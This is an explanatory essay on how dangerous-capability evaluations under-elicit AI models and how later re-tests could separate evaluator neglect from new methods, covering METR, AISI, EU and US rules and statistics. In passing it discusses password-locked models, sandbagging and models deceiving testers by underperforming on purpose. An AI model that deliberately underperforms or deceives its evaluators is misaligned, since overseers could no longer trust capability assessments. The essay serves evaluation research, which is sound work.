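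**Gains can reach tasks outside the training.** If training on programming examples improves a model's maths, this suggests that the model already knew some maths, because the examples cannot contain the answers to maths problems. In *Reference-Grafting*, measurements on school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. But training can also teach general habits, such as checking one's work, that help with many tasks. Gains may also fail to spread when failures have different causes. Grafts based on models prompted to fail recovered about 0% of the gap in password-locked models. Similarly, fixing an old checkpoint's badly formatted tool calls would not stop it from refusing to answer biology questions.

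The most convincing sign of a hidden ability is that a control model without it improves more slowly, because this comparison accounts for what the training itself can teach. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that deliberately creates this contrast. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly included models with no hidden ability, to catch investigators who were too quick to see one.

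A good control is hard to find for a real old checkpoint. A smaller model may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the ability. A copy saved earlier in training would be a closer match, like the early image models on which Park and colleagues' methods failed, but few developers publish such copies. An old model may also have partial knowledge of something, in which case fine-tuning can both reveal and teach it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model learned the codes for medical terms faster when it already had some knowledge of them.

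### Why natural abilities may be harder to unlock

Several features of password locks probably make them easier to undo than a natural failure. A locked model can follow one simple rule about the password, whereas an ordinary model may fail for several reasons that vary with the context. Greenblatt and colleagues had also just trained their models to perform the hidden task well, so the good behaviour was readily accessible. The weak answers came from a model imitating a strong one and were sometimes correct, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward.

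Locks added late in training may also be easier to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned the task first and got the lock through fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

Natural failures could be easier to overcome in one respect, because nothing has trained the model to avoid the right answer. Adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts greatly improved text-davinci-002, which had no lock to overcome. But Greenblatt and colleagues expect models may need many more examples when good answers are less prominent, and they consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate underperformance. An evaluator therefore can't assume a handful of examples would reveal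 everything an old checkpoint can do, even though a handful was often enough for locked models.

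## What an evaluator could have been expected to do at release

A re-test can find much more ability even if the first evaluators were careful. In 2020 hardly anyone knew that GPT-3 would do better at arithmetic if the prompt included intermediate steps, so it would be unfair to blame OpenAI's testers for missing that gain. By contrast, Palisade raised GPT-4o's score on hacking puzzles mostly with techniques that were already public when the model came out, so an evaluator who had stopped at a basic agent would have had a much weaker excuse.

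### Five questions about a missed ability

Whether an evaluator was at fault depends on what they knew and could do at the time.

1. Was the method known? This includes methods that only the developer knew. Some cases are unclear, such as Naptime, where debuggers and reasoning prompts were old but Project Zero's combination of them was new.
2. Was it affordable? Computing costs are often small, as they were for AISI's long hacking runs. Staff time and delay can cost much more, and Palisade needed five weeks to get its result with GPT-4o.
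3. Would a competent team have tried it? Nobody can try every published method, and many don't help. Tree of Thoughts was public too, and it added nothing to Palisade's score. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist by an outside critic, suggests a practical test for developers who keep their scaffolds private: run the same model in the best open-source scaffold and compare the scores. A developer whose own scaffold does much worse has missed something that others had already found.
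4. Did the result matter to the release decision? An error from 5% to 15% is harmless if the developer would have taken the same precautions at either score. It matters if it put the model on the wrong side of a danger threshold.
5. Did the developer disclose the test's limits? "The model failed in one attempt of ten turns" can be true even if 30 turns would have been enough. "The model cannot do this" is a much stronger claim. OpenAI warned that its hacking results for GPT-5 were probably lower bounds, so a higher score from an outside team would not contradict it.

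A team could do weak work and still report it honestly. If it used a poor scaffold but described the scaffold fully, readers could discount the score.

### Negligence and hindsight

In ordinary speech, people call an evaluator negligent for carelessly skipping something they should have done. Legal negligence requires more. In American and English law, a person who sues generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. A sloppy test that hurt no one would not qualify. Courts ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, so a team that sincerely did its best can still fail to take reasonable care.

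American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is unreasonable to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that five more weeks of testing would cost a developer $500,000 and have a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $1 billion in damage. The expected saving is $1 million, so the developer should do the testing. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected saving would be only $100,000. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well for AI models, but the formula shows why a test for help with biological weapons deserves more effort than a test for help with homework.

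Anyone who judges an old test also has to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who knew how the war had ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who did not.

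Re-tests encourage hindsight bias because they single out the method that worked. ReAct now looks like the obvious choice for GPT-4o on hacking puzzles, but in the small τ-bench experiment it was the worst of four scaffolds for the same model. It is fairer to compare the original test with a standard written before the re-test, because whoever wrote the standard did not know how the re-test would turn out.

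### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR published an example of such a standard in 2024. It gives evaluators two sets of tasks: a development set for improving the model's performance, and a test set that they keep for the final score. This makes it harder to raise the score with tricks that work only on particular tasks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools, and put it in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, run commands, see their output and continue when a task outgrows its context.
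2. Run the development tasks and sort the failures into the three types in the table below.
3. Work on the failures until no spurious ones remain. The evaluators can stop once they have also dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing.
4. Run the test tasks, and correct for any spurious failures.
5. Read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why it did.

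| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix would work on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development tasks |
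| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may cause trouble on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and leave what remains |

METR counts some failed runs as successes to estimate what a moderate amount of further work could get out of the model, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. For example, if a model fails only because it refuses, someone who steals the weights could probably remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

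The guidelines help distinguish some of the poor tests described earlier from the reasonable ones. Palisade's basic agent often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. An evaluator following METR's procedure would probably have noticed and fixed this. Meta's tests of whether models could exploit software flaws did not let the model run the program or reason before answering, so they fell below METR's minimum. However, METR wrote the guidelines for testing general autonomous abilities, not for benchmarks like Meta's.

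The evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin, the allowance they make for ability that later work might bring out, is large enough. METR explains in a footnote that the first declaration only has to mean that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. The evaluators don't have to rule out the possibility that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works very well within a week.

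METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed that the three types of failure respond to further work as it expected. Which failures count as spurious and which as real is also likely to change over time. METR's examples of real failures include difficulty fitting the important details of a long task into the model's context. Better summaries of the task history could reduce that problem without any change to the weights, so a failure that an evaluator rightly did not try to fix in 2024 might be easy to fix two years later.

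### AISI's 2025 protocol

In July 2025 AISI described its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist its researchers use for running elicitation as a scientific experiment. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a small pilot study, and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the model. The checklist also covers finding and fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

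Researchers report methods that failed as well as those that worked. AISI's reason is to save colleagues from repeating the work, but the record would also help anyone who later judged the test, because it would show which methods the researchers had tried without success rather than overlooked.

AISI also relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in their skill with these techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A test that matches what a lone amateur could do may therefore be a poor guide to what a well-funded group could do.

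AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and treats the more intuitive parts of its checklist as norms that will change. The published summary of its protocol sets no stopping point or safety margin, so the protocol is more useful for judging whether a team ran its experiments well than whether it ran enough of them. A more recent best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not settle how much elicitation is enough either. It leaves scaffold design to other guidance, including METR's evaluation protocol.

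### The EU's code of practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official text on elicitation. The chapter concerns only the most advanced models. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and they may choose another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

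Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, signatories must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques have to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix lists inference compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as things a developer might adjust. At a minimum, the elicitation must match

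- what the people likely to misuse the model could achieve, in the scenario under study
- how people are expected to use the model, including scaffolds and tools that the developer is planning or considering, and those it knows others use with similar models, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own.

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models generally accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A signatory held to the state of the art therefore can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors' tests were just as weak. But the forefront of research does not include methods that nobody has invented yet.

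The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods. That is a little less than Palisade spent on one set of hacking puzzles. The Code calls for evaluators to have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

Signatories must explain to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but the public may see only a summary.

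A developer's duties under the Code continue after release. It must update its report if there are reasonable grounds to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools, more inference compute and major advances in evaluation methods. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. Even if its original test was excellent, a signatory could therefore break its commitments by ignoring a new scaffold that overturned the result.

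Under the Code, developers can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the older model's developer under-elicited it, a newer model could be wrongly treated as safe. A re-test could correct this, because a developer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

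CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape what people expect of developers outside Europe, as a minimum standard of practice. Applying that standard to tests of GPT-4 or GPT-4o would still be unfair, because both models came out before anyone had agreed to it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) sets no standard for elicitation. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous abilities, along with summaries of the assessments and their results, but lets them choose the scaffold, budget and prompt.

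The law could still affect elicitation indirectly. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a promise in the framework to test with good scaffolds becomes binding. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that declared a model incapable of something after a hasty test might struggle to use that exception. A higher score from a later method would not, on its own, make the statement unreasonable.

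The legislature's findings mention "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, which resembles the language of negligence. But that passage expresses what the legislature hoped for, and the law's specific duties are mostly about transparency.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on due care. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports but no third-party audits. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law follows California's closely, so it probably also leaves elicitation methods to developers.

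### Foreseeable gains from methods that don't exist yet

An evaluator can sometimes foresee the approximate size of a gain before anyone has invented the method that produces it. When OpenAI released gpt-4-1106-preview in November 2023, nobody could have described CodeR, but anyone who followed the field could have expected outsiders to find much better ways of using the model to fix bugs. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2024 when it concluded that risk assessments should allow for later scaffolds.

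How much a developer could foresee depends on when it released the model. OpenAI had few precedents to learn from when it released GPT-3. By the end of 2023, Davidson and colleagues had documented many large gains from methods applied after training. After that, developers could no longer reasonably assume that a model's score at release would remain its best.

A developer can't test a model with a method that doesn't exist, but it can leave room for one. This is the purpose of a safety margin. In its simplest form, the developer treats a model as below a danger threshold only if

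measured ability × allowance for later gains < threshold

Suppose a developer considers a hacking time horizon of ten hours dangerous and measures a model's horizon at two hours. With a threefold allowance for gains from later elicitation, the projected horizon is six hours and the model passes. But AISI got a sevenfold gain from a larger token budget, and a gain of that size would put the model's horizon at fourteen hours, well over the limit.

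Gains from larger inference budgets are among the easiest to foresee, because prices per token keep falling. *The Inference Gap* describes "evaluation staleness", in which a safety test with a fixed inference budget misses what the same model can do with a larger one. Developers can partly measure this in advance by testing at several budgets and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest.

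The right allowance also depends on the quality of the original test. As GPT-4 Turbo's results on SWE-bench Lite showed, the same later scaffold brings a much larger gain over a poor setup than over a decent one. A developer that starts with a poor test needs a much larger allowance and may not know how much larger, so it is usually safer to improve the test first.

The Code requires signatories to include a margin but gives no number. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Re-tests of old checkpoints could show how accurate past assessments were. If good tests of past models typically underestimated capabilities by a factor of three, a developer that allowed for a factor of 1.5 would need to explain why its own test was better.

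### What developers disclosed in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes one model from each of eight developers and compares what the developer reported about elicitation with Appendix 3.2 of the Code.

| Developer and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after studying failures, and versions trained not to refuse |
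| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts on some hacking tests, tools, scaffolds, prompting and custom training |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts on hacking tests, tools, scaffolds and varied prompts |
| Meta (Llama 4), xAI (Grok 4), DeepSeek (R1), Z.ai (GLM-4.6), Alibaba (Qwen3-Max) | Not mentioned |

A developer marked "Not mentioned" may still have done elicitation, but outsiders can't check. This is most worrying for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because anyone can download their weights. Even OpenAI's report does not specify which tests used its custom training, scaffolds and prompts. Some of the models, including R1 and Llama 4, came out before the Code, so the table compares their reports with a later standard and doesn't show whether their developers broke a promise.

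Developers' written policies also leave a lot out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

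These totals cover far more than elicitation. The part that includes comparing test results with danger thresholds had a median of 21%, but it also covers security and other safeguards. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse than its framework promises. They found that many commitments are vague, which matters for judging old tests because if a developer never specified how hard it would try to elicit a model's capabilities, nobody can later show that it fell short of its promise.

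### The "Frontier Lag" audit of academic papers

Academic researchers don't decide whether to release a model, but others cite their papers as evidence of what AI can't do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. They compared the models in these papers with the best available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

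The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Most papers did not include the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 scored papers that did include the date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller in these papers because the estimated dates for the others are too late, which would make their models look more outdated than they were, or because researchers who report dates also choose better models.

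Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader would think it was about. Most of the gap they measured comes from testing a weaker model, so it is not an estimate of how much the same checkpoint could gain from better elicitation. They did not re-run any of the tests, and they make no claim about how many results would change.

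Of the 4,766 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 18.4% stated the date of testing. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Reporting was uneven even in leading medical journals. An earlier audit of 159 papers, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 96.9% reported the model's version, 49.1% the exact prompt and 6.3% whether the model had web access. Without these details, a re-tester who gets a higher score can't tell which change produced it, let alone whether the original researchers should have made that change themselves.

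### How much elicitation is enough

The developers' best defence is that elicitation has no clear stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point, noting that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. A developer could try to put in more skilled effort than any likely attacker, but the paper says this would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

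A developer may have a few dozen people and a few weeks for its tests, while outsiders have years and far more people, so some of them will probably find something the developer missed. Building another scaffold also takes time away from work on safeguards, which might reduce the danger more.

METR and the EU both limit how much elicitation they expect. METR lets evaluators stop after a reasonable search and holds them responsible only for known approaches that would predictably bring large gains. The EU's Code bases the minimum effort on expected uses and likely attackers. Developers can also adjust their effort according to how much they could do about a mistake. A company that publishes a model's weights has more reason to test hard, or to leave a large margin, than one that can still restrict access later.

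The same Google DeepMind paper warns against stopping elicitation too early. If a developer releases a model widely after little elicitation, someone may later discover a technique that shows the safeguards were inadequate. The harm then falls partly on people who had no say in how long the tests ran.

Evaluators are much easier to excuse for missing a capability that depended on a later invention than for missing one hidden by a flaw in their own test setup. No developer could have tried every scaffold that outsiders would build for GPT-4 over the following year. But an evaluator needs only the time to read the transcripts to notice that a model found the answer and ran out of turns before submitting it.

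## How a re-test could separate neglect from new methods

Evaluators could test an old checkpoint several times, changing one thing at a time, to estimate how much of its gain comes from methods the first team could have used and how much comes from later inventions. No published study appears to have done all of this for an old language model, so the following design is a proposal and its scores are invented.

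### Five scores for one checkpoint

Suppose a developer reported that a checkpoint solved 24% of 200 tasks. Two years later, evaluators still have the checkpoint, the tasks and the original scorer, and they compare five scores.

| Condition | Methods | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reported score | The developer's | The developer's | 24% |
| 2. Original procedure repeated | Same as 1 | Same as 1 | 26% |
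| 3. Release-date methods | The best that a competent team could have found at release | What that team could have afforded at release | 42% |
| 4. Later budget | Same as 3 | What a similar team can afford now | 48% |
| 5. Later methods | The best known now | Same as 4 | 66% |

The 42-point gap splits into steps of 2, 16, 6 and 18.

The 2-point difference between the reported score and the repeat is drift. Nobody has tried to get more out of the model yet, so the change comes from luck or from something the evaluators failed to reproduce, such as an old software library. Gains from the later steps should be measured from the repeat's 26%, because the evaluators got that score in the same environment as the later scores.

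The next 16 points come from methods that were available but unused. Any neglect would be reflected in this gain, but the size of the gain doesn't prove neglect. Whether there was neglect depends on whether a reasonable effort would have included those methods.

The larger budget, which added 6 points, became affordable only later. A team with $5 to spend per task could buy 500,000 tokens when a million cost $10, and 5 million once the price fell to $1. But if the developer could easily have paid for 5 million tokens per task at release and chose not to, condition 3 should have used the larger budget, and these 6 points should be counted with the 16.

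The last 18 points come from newly invented methods. If those methods include fine-tuning, the evaluators also need evidence that the training didn't teach the model the ability.

Staff time has to match too. If one team spends a week on condition 3 and another spends six months on condition 5, some of the 18 points will come from the extra work.

### How much could be chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of a score is

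SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. If two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.1 points for a score of 26% and 3.5 points for a score of 42%. The difference between them therefore has a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.5²), or about 4.7 points, and the 16-point step is about 3.4 standard errors. The same calculation for every step gives:

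| Step | Gain in points | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2 | 4.3 | 0.5 | −6.5 to 10.5 |
| Available but unused | 16 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 to 25.2 |
| Affordable only later | 6 | 5.0 | 1.2 | −3.7 to 15.7 |
| Newly invented | 18 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8.5 to 27.5 |

The 16-point and 18-point steps are very unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point step is not distinguishable from zero. The evaluators would need about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point gain this way.

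They also couldn't conclude that new inventions mattered more than unused methods, because the steps differ by only 2 points and the standard error of that difference is almost 7.

These figures make the test look more precise than it is if the tasks fall into related groups, as in SWE-bench, whose tasks all come from 12 projects. On a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. If the same happened here, the 16-point step would be about 1.1 standard errors.

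### Pairing tasks and repeating runs

Treating the runs as independent ignores the fact that the checkpoint attempts the same tasks each time. Some tasks are easy in every condition and some are hopeless. Comparing the runs task by task removes much of this variation. If a change gains g tasks and loses l, and d is the net gain as a share of all n tasks, the paired standard error is

SE = √(((g + l)/n − d²) / n)

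In the 6-point step, the number of solved tasks rises from 84 to 96. If the model solves 20 new tasks with the larger budget but fails 8 it had solved before, the standard error falls from 5.0 points to 2.6, and the step equals 2.3 standard errors. If it solves 37 new tasks and fails 25 it had solved before, the standard error is 3.9 points and the step equals 1.5 standard errors.

The less favourable case is realistic. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, yet the results disagreed on 12 tasks, or 31%. The same share of 200 tasks would be 62.

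Chance causes some disagreements, and repeating each run reduces its effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a 2-point change could easily be due to chance. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason et al. implied that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

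Suppose that random variation from run to run causes three-quarters of the variance in the less favourable case. Averaging five runs of each condition would cut the standard error from 3.9 points to 2.5, and the 6-point step would be 2.4 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example for HumanEval, in which pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

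Repeated runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, four runs per task remove half the variance of a score, and no number of runs removes more than two-thirds. The developer may also have run the original test only once, in which case the drift step will stay uncertain however many runs the evaluators do.

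Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw variation at temperature 0. In their own scaffold, temperature 0 also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Re-running only the tasks that the model failed, to save money, would produce a gain even if nothing had changed, because some of those failures were bad luck. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated recorded runs, results tended to be worse on tasks with a recorded success and better on tasks with a recorded failure, while the average over all tasks barely moved.

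### A precedent from logic solvers

The closest published precedent involves SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on another from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. These are the numbers of formulas that two of the solvers managed:

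| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solver on the new computer solves 158 more formulas than the old solver on the old computer. Changing the computer first adds 56 of these, and changing the solver then adds 102. Changing the solver first adds 40, and changing the computer then adds 118. The computer therefore accounts for 35% or 75% of the gain, depending on the order. Grasp, another old solver from 1996, improved only from 73 formulas to 76 on the new computer, so the benefit of better hardware depended heavily on the solver.

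*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes a similar experiment and suggests a reason for this. Programmers design chess engines for the computers of their day, so some of a new engine's advantage comes from using a big computer well. The experiment would measure how much computing power a new engine needs to beat an old one at the level the old one usually plays, and how much the old engine needs to beat the new one at the modern level.

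The same problem affects the invented re-test. Suppose the evaluators add a sixth score by running the later methods at the release-date budget.

| | Release-date budget | Later budget |
|---|---|---|
| Release-date methods | 42% | 48% |
| Later methods | 45% | 66% |

If the budget changes first, it adds 6 points and the methods add 18. If the methods change first, they add 3 points and the budget adds 21. Of the 24 points, 15 appear only when both change. This could happen if the later method summarises long histories, which is useful only when runs are long enough to need it. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares this kind of joint effect to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would be arbitrary to credit the 15 points to whichever change came second.

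One solution is to average each change's effect over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies this approach to financial forecasts. Here it would attribute 13.5 points to the budget and 10.5 to the methods.

The historical order makes more sense for judging neglect, because evaluators at release could have tried other release-date methods but not later ones. The 16-point step compares two things they could have done, and the sixth score doesn't change it. For the remaining 24 points, publishing all four scores is better than picking one split.

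Research on language models has used parts of the design. METR's partial re-tests compared old and new software on the same tasks, but did not try to find the best methods available when the models were released. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varies the model and scaffold independently on fixed tasks, and notes that researchers rarely separate the effects of the two. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend checking evaluators' declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the evaluators' score and by comparing the model's later performance with the evaluators' projections.

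*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes keeping the model fixed while giving it more freedom in stages. The model starts with no tools, then can run tests, then search for code, and finally write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. The paper also points out that developers' safety frameworks mostly call for re-assessment after new training, so a better scaffold alone may not lead to a re-test.

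### Dating a method

The boundary between release-date and later methods depends on which date the evaluators use. At least three can matter:

- when someone first described the method publicly, which for a preprint means its first version and not its later appearance at a conference
- when working code became available, or when the model's API first supported the feature
- when the developer first knew of the method internally.

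The dates when methods became public are a fair basis for judging outside evaluators, but developers may have known more. Google's Project Zero, for example, had been working on Naptime for months when GPT-4 Turbo came out, though OpenAI had no public description of it.

Outsiders can rarely establish what a developer knew. The developer could show them dated documents and code, but it has little reason to volunteer records that make its own test look weak. It would be better if developers deposited a list of known methods with an independent body when they release a model.

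A method published without code is harder to classify. Evaluators could count it as available if a competent engineer could have built it from the paper in the time allowed for testing. They also have to decide how to classify new combinations of old parts, such as CodeR. If reviewers disagree about a scaffold, the evaluators can run condition 3 with and without it. If the disputed scaffold raises the score from 42% to 47%, they should report that available methods would have added 16 to 21 points.

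Release day is also a strict cut-off, because nobody can build and test a method that came out the day before. Repeating condition 3 with a cut-off three months earlier would show how much the result depends on papers published in those last three months.

Evaluators should run the version of each scaffold that existed at the cut-off. Someone who downloads SWE-agent today may get years of later fixes under the same name. If the old code needs changes before it will run, evaluators should make as few as possible and record them. Fichte and colleagues had to edit several old solvers so they would build with a modern compiler.

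### Keeping hindsight out

Even if today's evaluators use only papers from before the cut-off, they may start with the method that later became popular, whereas a team at the time would have had to choose among dozens.

One protection is to register a plan before running anything, as Starace did for the GAIA experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that many agent experiments lack the safeguard of a separate test set because the experiment is the evaluation. For a re-test, the plan should fix the cut-off date, the methods, the budget and staff time for each condition, and the rule for when to stop improving a scaffold.

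Hindsight can still affect which methods are on the list. To limit this, evaluators could include the ten public scaffolds most popular at the cut-off, ranked by archived download or citation counts because today's counts reflect later events. They should then report all ten scores. If eight scaffolds reach about 40%, almost any competent team would have found most of the missing 16 points. If one reaches 42% and the rest stay near 28%, the developer may simply have picked one of the nine that didn't help much.

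Picking the best of ten scaffolds also inflates the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical runs on 500 tasks often had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which corresponds to about 2.4 points on 200 tasks. If all ten scaffolds were equally good, the highest score would be three to four points too high on average.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and computing the final score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests exploring with two to five tasks, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A final set of 200 tasks would therefore require at least 660 in total. But the document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more,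 so 50 or 100 extra tasks might be enough. It also recommends recording every setting the evaluators tried and why they dropped it.

Using AI agents to build the scaffolds raises a further problem, because a current model may have learned about years of later methods. Telling it to work as if it were 2023 probably wouldn't be enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes models that avoided mentioning later events when told to ignore them, but whose forecasts still benefited from what they knew.

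Limiting an agent's web searches to old pages doesn't fully solve this either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" restricted to dates before 2020. One result was an article about how the Electoral College works, which is relevant only because of what happened on January 6, 2021. Similarly, a search for old papers on agents might rank ReAct near the top because of its later success.

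These experiments concern forecasts, so they don't show how much hindsight would improve a scaffold. But an agent that has learned which methods became standard could easily favour them without saying why.

Several methods for keeping later information out of forecasting tests could be adapted to re-tests. *TEMPO* (2026) lists one existing approach, which is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. However, such a model might be a worse programmer than today's agents, which would bias condition 3 downwards. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that checks each claim a model makes and allows only those that pass into the final answer. Evaluators could similarly require a source from before the cut-off for every design choice and have a reviewer reject any choice without one.

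Ideally, researchers would measure how much hindsight remains by giving the same job to two agents that differ only in whether their training included the later text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage through this kind of comparison. Suitable pairs of agents would be hard to find, so the simplest safeguard is to use complete, unaltered scaffolds published before the cut-off.

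### Keeping answers out

In condition 5, contamination would make new methods look better than they are, and in condition 3 it would make the developer look more negligent than it was.

Later methods may raise a score because they contain answers to the original tasks or because their designers fitted them closely to the old benchmark. Evaluators can test for this by writing fresh tasks of the same kind and keeping them private until every run is over. The developer's reported score doesn't cover the fresh tasks, so evaluators can compare only conditions 2 to 5 on them. Suppose the available methods add 16 points on the original tasks and 15 on the fresh ones, while the later methods add 18 and 5. Leaked answers or close fitting may then explain why the later methods add so much less on the fresh tasks.

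If fresh tasks aren't available, transcripts can help evaluators spot memorisation. METR's guidelines list signs such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution, or a model writing a finished program straight out when the task normally takes a lot of debugging.

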